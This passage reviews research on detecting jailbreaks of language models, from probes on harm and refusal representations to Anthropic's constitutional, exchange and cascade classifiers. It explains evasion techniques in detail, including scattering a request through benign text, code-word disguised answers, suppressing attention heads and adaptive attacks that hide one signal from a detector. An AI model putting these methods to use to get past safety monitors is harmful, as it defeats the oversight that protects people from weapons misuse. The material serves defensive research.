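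## Whether models carry one internal signal of harm

Circuit breakers depend on the premise that harmful answers have similar representations, whatever attack produced them. Simko and colleagues' measurements only partly supported this premise.

The premise combines three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that a model has a signal of harm that researchers can detect on ordinary requests. The second is that the same signal appears with attacks and harms outside the data used to find it. The third is that the signal persists when an attacker tries to hide it. An experiment can support the first claim without settling the other two.

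### Finding a direction and training a probe

The simplest way to look for a signal is to compare averages. Researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through a model and record the representation h(x) of each prompt x at one layer and one token. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

This vector is a direction in the space of representations, and a new prompt's score, v · h(x), measures how far its representation lies along it. Suppose each representation had two numbers, with averages of (4, 3) for harmful prompts and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which gives v = (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The two averages score 4.8 and −0.2. A new prompt at (3, 2) scores 3.4, which is closer to the harmful average.

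A linear probe learns its weights from labelled examples instead. It estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful as

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to reduce −log p(x) on harmful prompts and −log(1 − p(x)) on harmless ones. The trained weights can point almost exactly along the difference of means, as they did when Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) trained probes on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*.

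Fomin's results showed that new prompts from the same sources as the training data are too easy a test. The detectors that Mishra and colleagues built from representations had an AUC of at least 0.998 on such prompts, but a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98. A more informative test leaves whole attacks or datasets out of training, or changes the wording of a request while keeping its meaning.

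A high score also does not prove that the model uses the direction. To test that, researchers add the direction to the model's representations, or remove it, and see whether the output changes.

### Harm and refusal are different signals

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied these methods to 13 open chat models. Removing a single direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, as Derya and Sunar (2026) recount in *Revisiting JBShield*. Token strings optimised to jailbreak a model worked by suppressing this direction. Later researchers found several independent refusal directions, according to *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026).

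A refusal direction may not represent harm. Models refuse most plainly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so comparing the two groups does not separate the harm in a request from the model's decision to refuse it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying models' mistakes. They recorded representations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that come before the model's reply. Harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests at the end of the request, but closer to requests that it answered at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

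Zhao and colleagues then asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A greater tendency to refuse would not explain the answer "Certainly", which makes this a good test. They also found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Further training that made models accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal.

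Mishra and colleagues confirmed the separation on a larger set of models by looking at prompts on which two models disagreed. For models A and B, take only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that A's harm score is higher for a prompt A refused than for one it answered, and define π_BA in the same way for B. The statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores measured the same property of the prompts, Π would be zero. B answered every prompt in this set that A refused, so a π_AB of 0.7 would mean a π_BA of 0.3. If each score followed its own model's decision, Π would be positive. The median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. Models therefore seem to share a signal at the end of the request that is largely unrelated to whether they will refuse.

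### What attacks do to the signal

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that many kinds of jailbreak weakened the harm signal by the end of the request, though by different amounts. Some attacks that weakened it only slightly still succeeded often.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in Llama-3.1-8B for three successful attacks, first on the prompt and then as the model wrote its answer.

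| Attack | Harm signal on the prompt | Refusal signal on the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona for the model to adopt | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weak |

While the model reads the prompt, its internal signals show no pattern common to the three attacks. While it writes the answer, the signals for two of the attacks resemble those for ordinary harmful text, and the signals for the third move partway towards them. This favours defences that act while the model writes, as circuit breakers do, over those that only screen the prompt. However, the measurement makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers took each group's signals at the token where they peaked, and a monitor would not know in advance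 which token that was.

The researchers then trained models so that harmful text would activate both signals together, on the prompt and in the answer. The average success rate across four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Circuit breakers only reduced the Qwen rate to 50.9%. Refusals of harmless requests on XSTest also fell on both models. But the code attack still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama, down from 35.0%. Chua and colleagues explain that their training strengthens a signal the model already has, and this attack produces very little of it.

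A developer may be able to detect the harm signal but not use it to control the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied a small Qwen model under an attack that supplies the first words of the answer. A monitor based on the harm representation caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. Adding the harm direction while the model was answering restored at best 71% to 83% of refusals, but it also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

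In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for the parts of a model that preserve the signal of harm under attack. They focused on attention heads, small components in each layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the representation of the current one. They paired harmful requests that a model refused when worded plainly with attack versions of the same requests that it answered. From about 10,000 attacks, they obtained only 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They then calculated how much each head contributed to the refusal direction in the middle layers.

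In Llama-3-8B, successful attacks suppressed 21 heads, mostly in the earliest layers, and made 17 others more active, mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers artificially suppressed eight of the heads that attacks suppress, the model answered 95.0% of harmful requests that it had almost always refused. When they suppressed 21 heads chosen at random, it answered 4.0%.

The harm signal that survives an attack is weaker than the original. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, average activation was 0.397 for plain harmful requests and 0.222 under attack. Suppressing the heads that attacks had made more active reduced the average under attack to 0.181, so other components must supply most of the remaining signal. These averages ignore sign, so they do not show whether an activation favours refusal or opposes it.

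Even so, a detector using a broader set of these activations worked well on most models. On disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, Qwen-7B's refusals scored 0.483 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. The detector scored 0.907, and WildGuard, a separate model that classifies the text alone, scored 0.978. Harmful prompts can evidently be recognised from a model's activations even when the model fails to refuse them, but a defender may not need the activations to do this.

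### From one category of harm to others

The best evidence of transfer between harms comes from models that accept images. Adding an image to a harmful request often makes such a model answer when it would have refused the text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, subtracted the average representation of refused requests from that of harmful requests that the model answered. This gave a direction d. They then measured how far the image had moved a new request along it:

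s = [h(image and text) − h(text)] · d

If this movement is a large enough part of the image's total effect, the defence subtracts s · d from the representation before the model starts answering.

To test whether a direction estimated from one category of harm works on others, the researchers estimated a separate direction from each of five categories: harm to animals, financial harm, privacy violations, self-harm and violence. Each estimate used 50 refusals and 50 successful attacks. They then used each direction to defend LLaVA-1.5-7B against the other four categories. Average attack success stayed within 1.8 percentage points of the result with their general direction. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 76.7% to 92.0% of the time, depending on the category. With a direction from another category, they succeeded 3.8% to 25.4% of the time, and financial harm was the hardest to block.

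Protection from circuit breakers had depended much more on how similar the new harm was to the training examples. One plausible reason for the difference is that d captures the change from refusing to answering rather than harm itself, since every example used to estimate it was harmful. A model could represent fraud and violence quite differently and still stop refusing both in the same way. The result supports a shared mechanism of failure across harms, at least when an image causes the failure. The defence does not cover text-only attacks.

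Wei, Li and colleagues also found that harmless requests, refused requests and successful attacks formed three distinct groups. They conclude that the models recognise harmful intent but fail to refuse. But the harmless requests came from a different dataset, so some of the separation may reflect the source of the data, as Fomin found with text prompts.

### Separating meaning from wording

A probe can appear to detect harm when it has only learned which words tend to accompany harm. Mishra and colleagues report that Wang and others (2025) found that probes on the last token failed on unfamiliar data and had learned trigger words. They also report that in Schwarz (2026), AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

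Their own experiment separates wording from meaning in two ways. First, they assembled 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether the request was harmful. The harmful requests used slang, technical language, persuasive arguments or jailbreak-style scenarios. Some harmless requests used the same kind of scenario, and others contained one or two words that made them sound violent or criminal.

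Second, they trained ordinary text classifiers on the same examples as the probes. One counted words and word pairs. Others used sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a small separate model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. If a probe does no better than these classifiers, the chat model's representations add little to what can be learned from the text alone.

The table shows medians over 15 chat models, with representations taken at the end of the request. Latent Guard is Zhao and colleagues' detector, which compares a prompt with the average representations of harmful and harmless prompts. For the last column, the researchers set each detector to flag as many harmless prompts as the chat model refused.

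| Method | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word counts | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings with a linear classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The chat model's own refusals | – | 32.1% |

The linear probe did better than word counts, so it learned more than vocabulary. But it did about as well as a linear classifier using sentence embeddings, and it caught no more harmful prompts than the model already refused. Its one clear advantage over the embedding classifier was on requests that used persuasive arguments, where its AUC was 0.11 higher. The advantage held for all 15 models, but required 2,000 training examples of each kind.

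Representations at the end of the prompt gave better detection, with Latent Guard catching 44% of harmful prompts there. But the score at that position largely follows the model's decision to refuse or answer, so an attack that changes the decision also weakens the detector. Across 38 ways of using the representations, all those that clearly beat the model's refusals at detecting harmful prompts followed its decisions closely. Part of their advantage came from how the researchers counted refusals, which was by searching replies for stock phrases. Of 135 sampled replies that this method had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help.

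These results conflict with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who reported that Latent Guard matched or beat Llama Guard 3. On persuasive jailbreaks of one Qwen model, they measured 75% accuracy for Latent Guard and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. But every prompt in that test was harmful, so flagging too much could not lower a detector's accuracy. When Mishra and colleagues put the same jailbreak-style scenarios around harmful and harmless requests, Latent Guard at its published threshold did little better than chance.

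### Requiring two signals at once

JBShield, a published detector, uses two directions. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plainly harmful prompts. It flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds:

flag x if s_toxic(x) ≥ T_toxic and s_jailbreak(x) ≥ T_jailbreak

Requiring both scores to flag a prompt reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose each score misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of harmless prompts, independently of the other. Requiring both gives 1% false alarms and 19% missed attacks, while accepting either one gives 19% false alarms and 1% missed attacks. When both are required, an attacker who knows the rule can evade detection more often than these averages imply, because they only need to hide one signal.

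JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded, but Derya and Sunar built a stronger one that succeeded up to 53.4% of the time. In that setting, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every attack prompt, but the toxic score always fell below its own. The detector flags a prompt only when both scores are above their thresholds, so it let these prompts through. Recalibrating it with different numbers of examples did not fix this.

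Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures how closely a prompt's representation aligns with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint f(x). The detector compares it with the average fingerprint μ of harmless prompts and, separately, of plainly harmful ones, using the Mahalanobis distance

d(x) = √[ (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) ]

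where Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together. With a single number that usually varies by 0.1, a gap of 0.3 would count as a distance of 3. The detector flags a prompt if it is far from both groups. Plainly harmful prompts pass through, and the model is left to refuse them.

At a false alarm rate of about 5%, the new detector caught all 164 attack prompts designed to beat JBShield, although it had not been trained on any jailbreaks. On nine other attacks it caught between 58% and 100%. It did worse than JBShield on three of these, including PAIR, where it caught 58% and JBShield caught 77%. JBShield, however, needs 30 examples of each attack family and must be told which family it is facing. Attacks optimised against the new detector with full knowledge of it succeeded at most 7% of the time and took about 13 times as many steps.

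The detector's success is evidence against a single signal of harm on the prompt. The detector works because prompts under attack resemble neither harmless prompts nor plainly harmful ones. If attacks left the representation of harm unchanged, the fingerprints of attacked prompts would match those of plainly harmful prompts, and the detector would miss them.

### Following a prompt through the layers

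*Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* also looks for something unusual in how a prompt moves through the model. It treats the representations of real prompts as points on a manifold, a curved surface within a larger space. At each layer, it records how harmless reference prompts rank among a new prompt's nearest neighbours. Harmless prompts tend to stay near other harmless prompts throughout, while jailbreaks tend to start near malicious prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. An outlier detector trained on the paths of harmless prompts flags prompts whose paths differ.

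*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports an average AUC of 0.94 for its detector across ten attacks on Llama-2-7B. When set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the detector flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. It still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on another model, Vicuna-7B, whereas almost all similar attacks evaded an older detector based on a refusal direction.

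Bailey and colleagues (2024) showed that attackers can optimise against representation-based defences so that a model behaves harmfully while its representations look harmless. The newer detectors make this harder, but the evidence for that comes from attacks that the detectors' own developers designed, and JBShield had also passed a test of that kind.

The experiments therefore support the idea that models carry a harm signal and that it transfers partly to new attacks and harms. They do not establish that the signal survives a determined adversary. It seems to transfer best once the model has begun to answer, although even then the code attack left only a weak signal. A developer can use the signal as one check among several if adding it improves on a text classifier trained on the same examples.

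## Classifiers that judge the answer together with the request

Some of the text classifiers in those comparisons judged only the prompt. A classifier can also read the answer as the chat model writes it, without needing access to the model's representations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues introduced in January 2025, work this way. The first version checked the request and the answer separately. Attackers learned to exploit this, and a later version checks the request and answer together.

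### Training classifiers from written rules

The developer begins by writing a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifiers should block and permit. Sharma and colleagues published one for chemical weapons. It restricts help with acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and with evading export controls and suppliers' checks. A much longer list of permitted content covers subjects such as medicines, school laboratory work and water purification. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, so that the classifiers learn to detect chemical weapons rather than wrongdoing in general.

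The rules become training data in three steps:

1. A model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Language models and other programs rewrite the examples in many styles without changing their meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, put them into the form of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes.
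3. The developer fine-tunes an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, together with ordinary harmless text.

Adding the examples of permitted content improved robustness by over 40%, probably because the classifiers could then better distinguish harmful chemistry from harmless chemistry. If the developer changes its definition of harm, it can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for new attacks.

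### Stopping an answer midway

The input classifier reads the request before the chat model answers, and the output classifier reads only the answer. Users expect to see the words as the model writes them, so the output classifier has to judge the answer before it is complete. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

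Each training answer has a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. For an answer of T tokens, training reduces the loss

L = λ · L_text + Σₖ₌₁ᵀ L_label(y, pₖ)

Here pₖ is the estimate after k tokens. L_label is −log pₖ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets the weight of L_text.

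By the end of training, pₖ is the highest raw estimate so far:

pₖ = max(q₁, …, qₖ)

If pₖ is the highest estimate so far, raw estimates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 give values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system is used, since it cannot take back a decision to stop. But using the maximum means that only the highest-scoring token affects the training update, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore started with the raw estimates and gradually moved to the maximum.

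The system can still stop an answer too late. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier cut off 117 answers only after they had revealed harmful information, according to a judge model.

### Which parts still depend on known attacks

The constitution and the output classifier target the harm. The constitution describes dangerous information without listing ways to ask for it, and the output classifier learns to recognise that information in an answer.

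Other parts of the system rely on attack patterns. The rewriting step uses known jailbreaks, and the first prototype also trained on attacks written by a language model given descriptions of known techniques. The input classifier is instructed to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, regardless of what the message contains, so a parent who teaches it an invented code for a treasure hunt could trigger this rule.

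The rule exists because the output classifier cannot judge an answer whose content is disguised. The input classifier therefore mainly needs to catch disguises that would hide the answer, which is a narrower task than general jailbreak detection. This division of work is sensible, but a new disguise can defeat the output classifier, which is the part of the system that targets the harm.

Anthropic still responds to individual attacks. When it brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier that blocked one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

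### How the first system performed

Sharma and colleagues focused mainly on universal jailbreaks, strategies that each work on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. A non-expert who wants to make a weapon needs good answers to many questions and cannot easily tell when one is wrong.

They illustrate this with a process of 50 steps. They assume that a person completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An unguarded model always gives full detail. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume that a guarded model gives full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, so each step succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chances of completing all 50 steps are

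Unguarded: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08
Guarded: 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000002

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the person can't recover from a mistake by asking again. A real attacker could do much better, but partial protection on each question could still add up to strong protection over a long project.

To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to red-team it, meaning to attack it with permission to find its weaknesses. About 183 took an active part. They knew how the system was built and had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours in total, based on usage logs and their own reports.

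No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. No report answered more than five in full detail. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

This prototype refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the result shows what classifiers can do when over-refusal hardly matters. The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different defences in place:

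| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training rarely gave a harmful answer, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. The input classifier made the largest difference, but the researchers added it first, and the output classifier might have caught many of the same attacks.

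They then built a more practical system that covered only chemical weapons and tested it automatically on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts, which used techniques absent from the rewriting step. The chat model blocked 14% of these attempts by itself and over 95% with the classifiers.

Although these attacks were new to the input classifier, the answers they produced may not have been new to the output classifier. Output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the others, as one would expect if new disguises lead to familiar kinds of harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the held-out attacks tended to make the chat model perform worse, and its poorer answers may have looked more suspicious.

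The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which Sharma and colleagues found was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. But the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations and wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get a system guarded by the classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak and another had found a borderline one.

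The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week instead of updating them as attacks came in. Even so, the challenge showed that the system could not withstand every universal jailbreak.

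### Scattered requests and disguised answers

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described two weaknesses they had found through further testing. One is that an attacker can break a harmful request into pieces and scatter them through a long, harmless-looking text, such as a computer program. The chat model puts the pieces together, but the input classifier may not flag any of them.

An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer. The output classifier can learn to read common encodings, but some answers make sense only alongside the request. If the user tells the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", the instructions may look like cookery to a classifier that sees only the answer.

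Even with more training, a classifier that scores only the answer cannot distinguish some harmful exchanges from harmless ones. For example, an answer that explains how to mix two flavourings is harmless if the user asked for a cake recipe, but harmful if the request used the flavourings as code words for something dangerous. The classifier gives the answer the same score in both cases, so it must either block the recipe or release the dangerous instructions. A classifier that also takes the request as input can score the two exchanges differently.

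The harm therefore depends on what the answer means to the person who asked, so its text alone is not an invariant of the harm. The conversation often contains the information needed to work out that meaning. Glukhov and colleagues' argument against output filters does not rule out a filter that uses this information.

### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier judges the model's answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first reads only the request, then checks the answer a few tokens at a time as the chat model writes it. It stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't need to reread the conversation at every check. Cunningham and colleagues did not need a new training method, because their existing input classifier also worked well when they gave it the answer.

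The classifier can use the request to interpret substituted words in a disguised answer. If the request is scattered in pieces, the classifier may still detect it when the model begins to put them together. The reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that the input classifier had learned to block, so part of this protection still comes from recognising familiar disguises.

The researchers compared the exchange classifier with their own version of the earlier system, setting both to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Participants looked for universal jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn at least $25,000 for the best attacks.

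They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, which they defined as attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model. This measure is their own, and Anthropic acknowledged later in 2026 that developers had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
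|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Attacks that answered all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average reported time to find those attacks | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Refusals on real traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative cost of the classifiers | 100 | 150 |

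Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as cutting successful attempts by more than half, but the counts are too small to establish that. If both systems were equally easy to break, we would expect three or four of the 15 vulnerabilities among the exchange classifier's queries, and there would be two or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. A later system that also used exchange classifiers had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate, which makes the improvement more credible. However, the researchers had also changed the questions, the rewards and the underlying classifiers by then.

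The two systems also guarded different chat models. Cunningham and colleagues do not think this matters much, because earlier tests suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. A larger problem may be that the exchange classifier used a bigger model than the earlier output classifier did, so some of the improvement could come from its size rather than from its access to the request. The argument about food flavourings gives a reason to expect that access to help, but the experiment does not measure how much.

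An exchange classifier can still miss a meaning that depends on information outside the conversation. For example, a user might ask about a harmless process while knowing that it also works for a dangerous one, and the conversation would not contain that information.

A classifier that judges the answer together with the request can also fail if the chat model decodes a disguise that the classifier cannot. One remedy is to have the chat model judge the exchange itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and it should improve as the model does.

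On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they do not account for its mistakes. A 1% false alarm rate would be high for a system that blocked answers, but self-assessment runs after the model has responded and helps Anthropic find misuse. An attack that manipulates the model's answer might also distort its assessment, so self-assessment is safer as an addition to a separate classifier than as a replacement for one.

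### What a disguise costs the attacker

When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer, its score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Researchers call such a loss a jailbreak tax and usually express it as a share of the original score:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without the attack − accuracy under the attack) / accuracy without the attack

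The two attacks therefore had taxes of 56% and 34%. Random guessing would score 25% on this test, so the more damaging attack left the model only slightly better than chance. This loss of accuracy protects against someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong.

The researchers were not reassured, because the two attacks differed so much. If some disguises do less damage than others, attackers can look for ones that do even less. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had already found that some attacks reduced performance by up to 91% while others had no effect. It found no sign that more capable models lost less, at least among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

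More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using harmless biology questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and counted the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average jailbreak tax was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Much of the difference arose because larger models could read ciphers that smaller ones could not.

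The tax was still higher on difficult tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, the tax averaged 40%. An attacker who needs help with a long project may therefore lose more than one who needs a few facts.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so an attack is not necessarily useful just because it preserves most of the model's ability. But Zhu and colleagues found that a strong automated attack could evade deployed classifiers with almost no loss of ability. They recommend that safety cases, developers' structured arguments that a model is safe enough to release, not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable.

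Better decoding can also help defenders if they improve the classifier along with the chat model. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently more robust, and that larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on new attacks. But larger classifiers cost more to run on every conversation.

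## Classifier cascades: checking all traffic at low cost

Nearly all conversations with a chat assistant are harmless, so a developer who runs a large classifier on all of them spends most of the money on traffic that needs little checking. A classifier cascade runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a more expensive one. Anthropic and OpenAI use this design, and Google DeepMind has published tests of it.

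### Escalating instead of refusing

A classifier that refuses requests must raise very few false alarms, because each one leaves a user without an answer, but one that only escalates requests to a second classifier can raise many more. Suppose the first classifier flags 10% of a million harmless exchanges. Refusing all of those would block 100,000 answers. If they instead go to a better classifier that would flag only 0.1% of the full million by itself, the system blocks at most 1,000 answers, because it refuses only what both classifiers flag.

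The drawback is that the second, more accurate classifier only checks what the first one flags, so it cannot correct the first one's misses. If the first classifier catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%. When Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage version of their exchange classifier, they therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. At that setting, the first classifier escalated about 10% of traffic.

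If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the system escalates a share e of traffic, the average cost is

C = c₁ + e · c₂

The first classifier in this system used about a third as much compute as the second. With c₂ = 1, the total is 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43, and the first classifier accounts for about 77% of it, as the researchers report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than their earlier exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from newer underlying models and a more efficient way of running them. The updated second classifier by itself already used three times less compute than the earlier one.

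Paid red-teamers found high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade at about the same rate as in the exchange classifier, though they needed less time on average. None of their attacks got the model to answer all eight test questions in enough detail to count as a universal jailbreak. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

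### Training a probe to follow an answer

The first-stage classifier accounted for most of the computation, so escalating less traffic would have saved little. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, which uses representations that the chat model has already computed. For a model with 46 layers and representations of 4,096 numbers, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

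The probe has to score the exchange continuously as the model writes, but each training example has only one label, for the exchange as a whole. Suppose two exchanges open with the same general chemistry question and answer. One goes on to nerve agents and has the label "harmful", while the other goes on to homework and has the label "harmless". If training gave every token the label of its exchange, the probe would see the shared opening once with each label. The loss on the opening would be

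− log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. The probe would learn to treat an ordinary chemistry question as an even bet, and the system would escalate or block many students. The opening really is harmless, so training should not penalise the probe for scoring it that way.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training. The probe's raw score at token t is a logit, z_t, which converts to a probability through σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), so a logit of zero means 50%. Their first change was to average the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

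z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −4 each, the average is −3.25, and the single high score does not raise an alarm. A run of sixteen tokens that each score 2 averages 2. In use, the system replaces this sixteen-token average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it then has to store only one number.

They also gave more weight to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. With y as the label of the exchange and ℓ as the usual loss at one position, the total is

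L = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The constant τ, which they set to 1, determines how strongly the weights favour high scores. Take an exchange with three positions, two in the opening that score −3 and one at the end that scores 2. The weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, and the loss depends on the label as follows:

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
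|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmless | 0.74 | 2.10 |

If the exchange is harmful, the loss barely penalizes the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, a high score at the end is a false alarm and dominates the loss, which is appropriate because a single flag can stop an answer. The weighting resembles the running maximum that Sharma and colleagues used for the first output classifier, but it lets several high-scoring positions affect training instead of one.

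The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges with red-teamers whose work they had not trained it on. With both changes and all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat the low-compute text classifier and almost matched the high-compute one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Leaving out either change or using fewer layers made the probe worse.

Combining the probe with the more compute-intensive classifier worked much better than using either alone. Their scores on jailbreak attempts were less closely correlated than those of the two text classifiers, so each could catch attacks that the other missed. In contrast, using representations in the prompt detectors that Mishra and colleagues tested added little to a text classifier. The Anthropic probe had a narrower subject to learn and could monitor the answer as well as the request.

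However, these were recorded attacks that nobody had designed to evade the probe. Anthropic considers a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its output. That is plausible when the attackers are customers who cannot inspect the representations, but Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker who can optimise against them may succeed.

### The production system of January 2026

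The final system runs a probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system calls a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

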